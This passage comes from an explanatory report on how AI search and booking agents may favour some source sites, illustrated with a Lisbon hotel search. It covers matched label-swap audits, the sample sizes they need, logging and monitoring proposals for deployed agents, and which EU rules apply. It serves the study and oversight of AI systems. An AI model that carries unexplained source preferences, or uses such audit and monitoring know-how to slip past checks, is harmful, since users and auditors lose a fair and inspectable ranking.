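The traveller could inspect and change such a rule, but it would not cover the whole search. The software could not sort a hotel that the search service had never returned. If the model misread a page and recorded that the €120 hotel had no lift, the software would remove that hotel. Software can easily sort by price, but the model would still have to judge which hotels are "quiet but close to restaurants".

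Another option is to hide the sources while the model compares the hotels. Song and colleagues found that this weakens the model's source preferences but does not eliminate them. It is also harder than deleting web addresses, because the researchers needed a list of site names and their variants, and had to treat words such as "Target" and "Medium" differently depending on capitalisation. Hiding the source would also remove information that some travellers want, such as whether a booking site has honoured cancellations.

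Users who leave the ranking to a shopping or booking platform would not get a neutral one either. Khan and colleagues compared the models' choices with those of Amazon's BuyBox, the algorithm that picks the default seller for a product. The BuyBox heavily favoured products that Amazon sold or shipped itself, while the models gave more weight to ratings and price. A traveller who used a booking site's "recommended" order instead of the agent's might still get a ranking that reflects unexplained preferences.

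A user who has found a good rule can keep it in a fixed workflow. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, built a system that turns an agent's finished run into a diagram whose steps the user can edit and run again. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed runs with it and then completed related tasks. They understood the runs and detected errors better with the diagram than with only the prompt-based version. On the related tasks, there was no significant difference in success, time or difficulty between editing the diagram and rewriting the earlier prompt.

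The traveller could use such a diagram to add a search on a second booking site and keep that step for a later trip to Porto. The workflow could also save what the agent rejects. In one of the publicly shared workflows that Wu and colleagues examined, an AI step sorts news items by relevance, sending the relevant ones to a messaging service and the rest to a spreadsheet. A hotel workflow could save the nine rejected hotels in the same way. An AI model would still do the sorting, so its source preferences could determine which hotels were rejected.

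### What control costs

Each additional decision takes up some of the time the agent was meant to save. If the Lisbon agent asked about each of the nine rejections and the traveller took ten seconds per answer, the questions would take 90 seconds, twice as long as the original run. Wu and colleagues cite research on the trade-off between interrupting the work with frequent requests for confirmation and waiting until the end, when mistakes may have accumulated and become harder to correct.

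In the experiment by He and colleagues, participants found the work more mentally demanding, more rushed and more frustrating when they edited plans, and checking the steps took more effort. The researchers also report that involvement made people less confident in their decisions. Some loss of confidence may be appropriate when an agent is often wrong, but participants did not get better at telling which plans to trust.

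Asking for all the user's preferences at the start would reduce interruptions, but people do not always know them yet. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that users' ideas of a correct result often changed as they worked with the agent. A traveller who first asks for the lowest price might decide that paying on arrival matters more only after discovering that the cheapest booking site charges in advance.

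Users also have to know what needs correcting. All eight participants in the first study by Sabouri and colleagues wanted a "second pair of eyes", because they were often unsure what to question. Five hesitated to make changes because they could not predict how these would affect later steps. Pista therefore suggests questions and edits, and its saved branches make mistakes easier to undo. But a model that favours a booking site without recording this as a decision may not suggest a question about it.

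The strongest instruction in the tests by Song and colleagues required the user to name the disfavoured shop. To do the same, the Lisbon traveller would need to know which booking sites their model avoids, and these can differ between models. Qwen3-30B-A3B favoured Forbes Travel Guide by 22 points, while Llama-4-Maverick disfavoured it by 20. An instruction to give that site more credit might correct Llama's choices, but it would make Qwen favour the site even more.

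## Finding bias across many runs: audits and disclosure rules

Before travellers can tell an agent to give a neglected booking site more credit, someone has to find out which sites it neglects. A single log cannot show this, however complete it is, because it covers only the run that took place. To measure the effect of a booking site, someone also has to know what the agent would have chosen if the same hotels had appeared under each other's sites:

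effect of the source = chance of selecting a hotel under site A − chance of selecting the same hotel under site B

If the Lisbon agent picks a €130 hotel on site A over a €120 hotel on site B, the missing comparison is a run with the two sites swapped.

Repeating the search does not help much, because each hotel keeps its site and the results change anyway. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, sent 100 queries twice, at the same moment, to three Google services. These were the ordinary search engine, AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries above the search results) and the model Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search. They compared the two lists of sources using Jaccard similarity:

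Jaccard similarity = sources on both lists / sources on at least one list

The average was 0.78 for ordinary search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. A value of 0.46 means that two lists of ten sources share about six. A hotel page that appears in one log and not in the next may therefore have dropped out by chance.

### How many runs a comparison takes

Suppose an auditor can change the address that the agent sees beside a hotel. The agent selects hotels 57.5% of the time under one site's address and 42.5% of the time under another's. That gap of 15 percentage points is as large as the median score that Song and colleagues found for favoured sources. The number of runs needed in each of the two groups is

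n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.15² ≈ 174

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no preference. The 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size (80% power). The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no choice near 50% (0.5 × 0.5), and 0.15 is the gap. The two groups need 348 runs in total, or more than four hours of searching at 45 seconds per run. Detecting a gap of 5 points would take nine times as many runs.

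An auditor who shows the agent the same list twice, with only the addresses swapped, needs fewer runs. If the swap changes a hotel's outcome in 25% of pairs, favouring one site in 20% and the other in 5%, about 85 pairs are enough.

The runs must also be independent. Repeating the Lisbon request 174 times would reveal little about the two sites because every run would compare the same two hotels, so the auditor needs many different requests. Testing many sites also produces false findings by chance. In the study by Song and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Luna encountered 209 accommodation sites, and separate tests at the 5% level would flag about ten of them even if the model had no bias for or against any site. The researchers therefore used a correction that limits the expected share of false findings among the flagged sites to 5%.

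A traveller has perhaps five searches to judge an agent by. Suppose each search offered two equally suitable hotels, one of them on site A, and the agent chose site A at least four times. An agent that picks site A 57.5% of the time would do this in 30% of such sets of five, but an agent with no preference would do it in 19%. Real searches are even less informative, because they involve different cities and hotels that are not equally suitable.

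Some patterns in how an AI service chooses sources are visible only across many answers. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) reports that a public AI service in Iceland never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source, in 287 answers based on web searches. Someone reading one of those answers would have had no reason to find RÚV's absence strange.

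### What an outside auditor needs

The RÚV count does not show the cause, and a source can be missing for an innocent reason. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and the *New York Times*, although Google's search engine and AI Overviews each retrieved them for at least 20 queries. The publishers were missing because all 21 had blocked Google-Extended, the crawler setting that lets sites refuse Gemini the use of their content, not because the model preferred other sources.

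To separate such causes, an auditor needs both the list of results that reached the model and the sources it cited. Deployed tools usually show only the citations. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating citations as a complete record of what a system retrieved, and points to earlier work that distinguished the pages a model apparently visited from those it cited. If the provider supplies the result lists, keeping them in a tamper-evident log would help the auditor detect later edits.

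The auditor also has to repeat queries under the same conditions. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, opened a fresh browser for every query so earlier searches could not influence the results. Grossman and colleagues found the device mattered more than the location. Similarity between two sets of AI Overview sources fell from 0.66 to 0.55 when they switched between a phone and a desktop, but only to 0.64 when they switched between New Jersey and Texas. Small changes in wording, such as "what's" for "what is", also changed the sources.

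The auditor must know which model answered, since an update can reverse a preference, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference among the rows of a shop page. Testing a model through its API may not show how the public product behaves. In an audit of questions about mental health, *Sources of Truth* (2026) reports an average of 22.0 citations per response from ChatGPT but only 3.8 from gpt-5.4-mini, the OpenAI model tested through the API, which searched the web for only about half of the requests. Google's and Perplexity's products behaved much more like the models tested for comparison, so the problem varies by company.

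The hardest requirement to meet is control over the source labels. Song and colleagues could mask and swap addresses because they ran the agents themselves and controlled the text each model read. An outsider testing a finished product cannot do this without changing what Booking.com and Expedia publish. The product's provider could do it easily, because its own software passes the search results to the model.

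### What audits of deployed tools have found

Outside auditors don't control the labels, so they have mostly counted which sites AI search tools cite. These counts measure exposure, or which sources users see. Exposure matters because few users look further. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which people clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

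The counts show that AI search tools choose different sources from ordinary search engines. For queries where all three Google services returned sources, Grossman and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.18 between the sources in AI Overviews and those on the first page of ordinary results. For local queries, the type closest to a hotel search, it was 0.14. AI Overviews and Gemini had even less in common (0.11), although Google builds both on Gemini models.

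Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending queries on Google in March and April 2026 and obtained 7,583 AI Overviews. In these summaries, 29.8% of the cited domains did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. The researchers conclude that Google uses a different mechanism to select sources for the summaries than to rank ordinary results. Some of the missing domains could have been on the second page, which the researchers did not collect, but a user comparing the summary with the results below it would not have seen them either.

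Two audits found that search companies' tools often cite the companies' own sites. Grossman and colleagues report that AI Overviews cited google.com and YouTube more often than ordinary Google search did. The pattern is much stronger at Baidu, the Chinese search company. For *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent 500 queries in Chinese and English to both companies in June and July 2026. The most-cited site in Baidu's Chinese summaries supplied 27.1% of the references, compared with 6.6% for the most-cited site in Google's. Baidu's encyclopaedia, publishing platform and question-and-answer service were among the sites it cited most.

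These figures would justify an investigation, but they do not prove that either company favours its own name. Baidu's encyclopaedia may answer many Chinese queries well, and YouTube has a huge range of videos. Distinguishing favouritism from these explanations would require comparing equally suitable pages or swapping their labels.

Auditors disagree about whether AI tools choose more credible sources than ordinary search does. Xu and colleagues scored domains for credibility from 0 to 1 and found that sources in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, while first-page results averaged 0.61. In an earlier audit, Aral and colleagues found the cited sources less credible than ordinary results. For queries about politicians, Grossman and colleagues found that 11.4% of the rated sources in AI Overviews had questionable ratings, compared with 15.0% in Gemini and 10.6% in ordinary search.

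Differences in method could explain much of this disagreement. Xu and colleagues used a continuous score, while the other two teams used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which sorts outlets into categories. More than half of Xu and colleagues' queries concerned sport, and their score covered only 60% of the cited links and 49% of the first-page links. The score also rates the credibility of news domains, so it would be of little use for judging a guesthouse's website.

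Some weaknesses in a source are invisible even when the log names it. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment through their ordinary interfaces. They ran detection software on 19,154 cited pages and classified about 16% as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The true figures may be higher, because the detector missed 31% of articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text, assuming all those articles were AI-generated. AI-generated pages are not necessarily wrong, but a user who sees only a web address cannot take into account whether a page is AI-generated.

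Most of these tools answer a question in one step, whereas a search agent may open pages and search again. The audits also cover mainly informational queries. They show that AI systems expose users to a different selection of sources, but not how much of the difference comes from a preference for particular sites.

### Which rules apply to a search agent

European Union law already requires some companies to keep logs or explain their rankings. Whether these duties would help the Lisbon traveller depends on what kind of service the agent counts as.

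Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and monitoring by its deployers. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The article does not list explaining why the system ranked one item above another as a purpose of logging, and it does not require anyone to show the log to the person who receives the result.

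Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system, and they must remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, according to the text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. The law firm Taylor Wessing adds that deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

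None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to The National Law Review. For systems covered by the EU's product safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. An agent that ranks job applicants could fall under these rules, but one that does an ordinary hotel search would not.

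The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, addresses ranking more directly. Article 27 applies to online platforms, which store information for their users and make it available to the public. A platform that uses a recommender system must state the system's main parameters in its terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If the platform offers several ways to order items, users must be able to switch between them easily, but Article 27 does not require it to offer more than one.

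An independent agent that reads other companies' websites and writes a private answer probably does not count as such a platform. A booking site that added an agent to its own service would have a harder time arguing that Article 27 did not apply. Article 38 also requires very large platforms and search engines to offer an option that does not rely on profiling. That option would not remove a preference for Booking.com, because the agent can favour the site without knowing anything about the traveller.

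Article 5 of the EU's 2019 regulation on fairness for business users requires platforms that connect businesses with consumers to explain the main parameters of their rankings in their terms and conditions. Search engines must publish a similar description. The regulation defines a search engine as a service that searches, in principle, all websites in response to queries on any subject, so a general search agent might qualify. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation, so it is an uncertain basis for new duties.

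| Rule | Does it cover the Lisbon agent? | Log | Explanation of ranking | Choice for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 26 | No, unless the agent works in a high-risk field | Required | Not required | The overseer must be able to override or stop the system |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Probably not, unless it is part of an online platform | Not required | Main parameters | Easy switching, if the platform offers several options |
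| 2019 regulation, Article 5 | Possibly, as a search engine | Not required | Main parameters | Not required |

Even if the disclosure rules applied, they might miss a learned preference. A company can easily list price, distance and guest ratings as parameters because its engineers chose them. But a model can pick up a 15-point preference for a site in training without anyone choosing it. The company would discover that preference only by running the kind of test an auditor would run, and it can write a general description of its parameters without running one.

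### Who can use the logs

A log that is of little use to one traveller can still be useful to someone who has thousands of logs. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan summarises a 2024 proposal he made with researchers from several institutions for watching agents after release. They proposed identifiers that tell other parties when they are dealing with an agent, real-time monitoring that flags suspect behaviour, and activity logs for later review. The proposal focuses on the companies that run agents for users, because these companies tend to have access to all of an agent's inputs and outputs.

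Chan gives one reason for keeping logs: people may recognise some harms only long after they occur. This reason fits source preference well, because real-time monitoring suits clear rule violations and choosing one hotel over another breaks no rule. He also warns that information reduces risk only if someone has an effective process for acting on it.

Pooled logs threaten privacy because a person's searches can reveal their health, finances and travel plans. Chan suggests recording less detail in some cases, for example only that an agent used a certain tool. This would protect users' privacy but remove the result lists that an auditor needs. A provider could instead run the comparisons on invented requests, which would expose nobody's private information but may differ from what people really ask.

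Cost is a smaller obstacle to auditing for bias than to monitoring agents in general. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, argue that recording every reasoning step and tool call would be impractical for a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. They recommend closer monitoring where the stakes are higher, and note that network security teams learned to record samples, such as one data packet in 1,000. Sampling could easily miss a single dangerous action, but it works well for estimating a rate. If an agent ran a million hotel searches a month, recording one in 1,000 would give auditors 1,000 result lists for building matched comparisons.

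Srikumar and Nguyen also want a shared format that records which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. To show source preference, the format would have to include the results the agent rejected. Their advice to focus on high-stakes uses could leave hotel searches almost unmonitored, even though a small preference repeated across millions of searches can shift a lot of business from one site to another.

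### Who is responsible for the agent's choices

A log can also shift blame to users, because a provider that has displayed every step can argue that the user had the chance to object. Passi and Singh warn that users risk becoming "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who absorb the blame for failures that others shaped. The people and organisations that use agents bear the consequences of design decisions made by the companies that build them.

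The argument is strong for source preference because the user cannot prevent the harm. The traveller cannot swap the labels, does not have 348 comparable runs and cannot retrain the model, and reading the log more carefully would not change that. Passi and Singh base their warning on fieldwork with scientists and on earlier research, not on cases in which a company blamed a consumer for an agent's choice of sources, so how often this happens is unknown.

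One reply is that users should keep some responsibility because they know things about their own aims that no auditor does. Passi and Singh partly support this, writing that what counts as a failure depends on the user's field, task and expertise. An auditor who treats two hotels as equally suitable because they meet the same four requirements could be wrong about the traveller, who may be arriving at midnight or may have had trouble getting a refund from one of the booking sites.

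This is a good reason to let users set priorities and reject recommendations, but it does not make them responsible for detecting a bias that appears only across hundreds of searches. Travellers who know they will arrive at midnight can use that to judge the Hotel Miradouro Azul, but not to work out how often the agent passes over hotels from site B.

Passi and Singh would divide the work between the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them. They recommend that organisations secure access to relevant logs and the right to an independent assessment before adopting an agent, so that neither depends on the seller's goodwill after something goes wrong. They also want organisations to decide who may demand a rerun or contest a result, and to give those people enough time and training.

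Unlike an employer, a traveller who accepts standard conditions on a phone cannot negotiate such terms, so the provider, a regulator or an independent auditor with sufficient access would have to do the testing for consumers. If one of them published the agent's preference scores for each model version, a traveller who distrusted site A could see that the agent favoured it by 15 points and decide to search site B as well.
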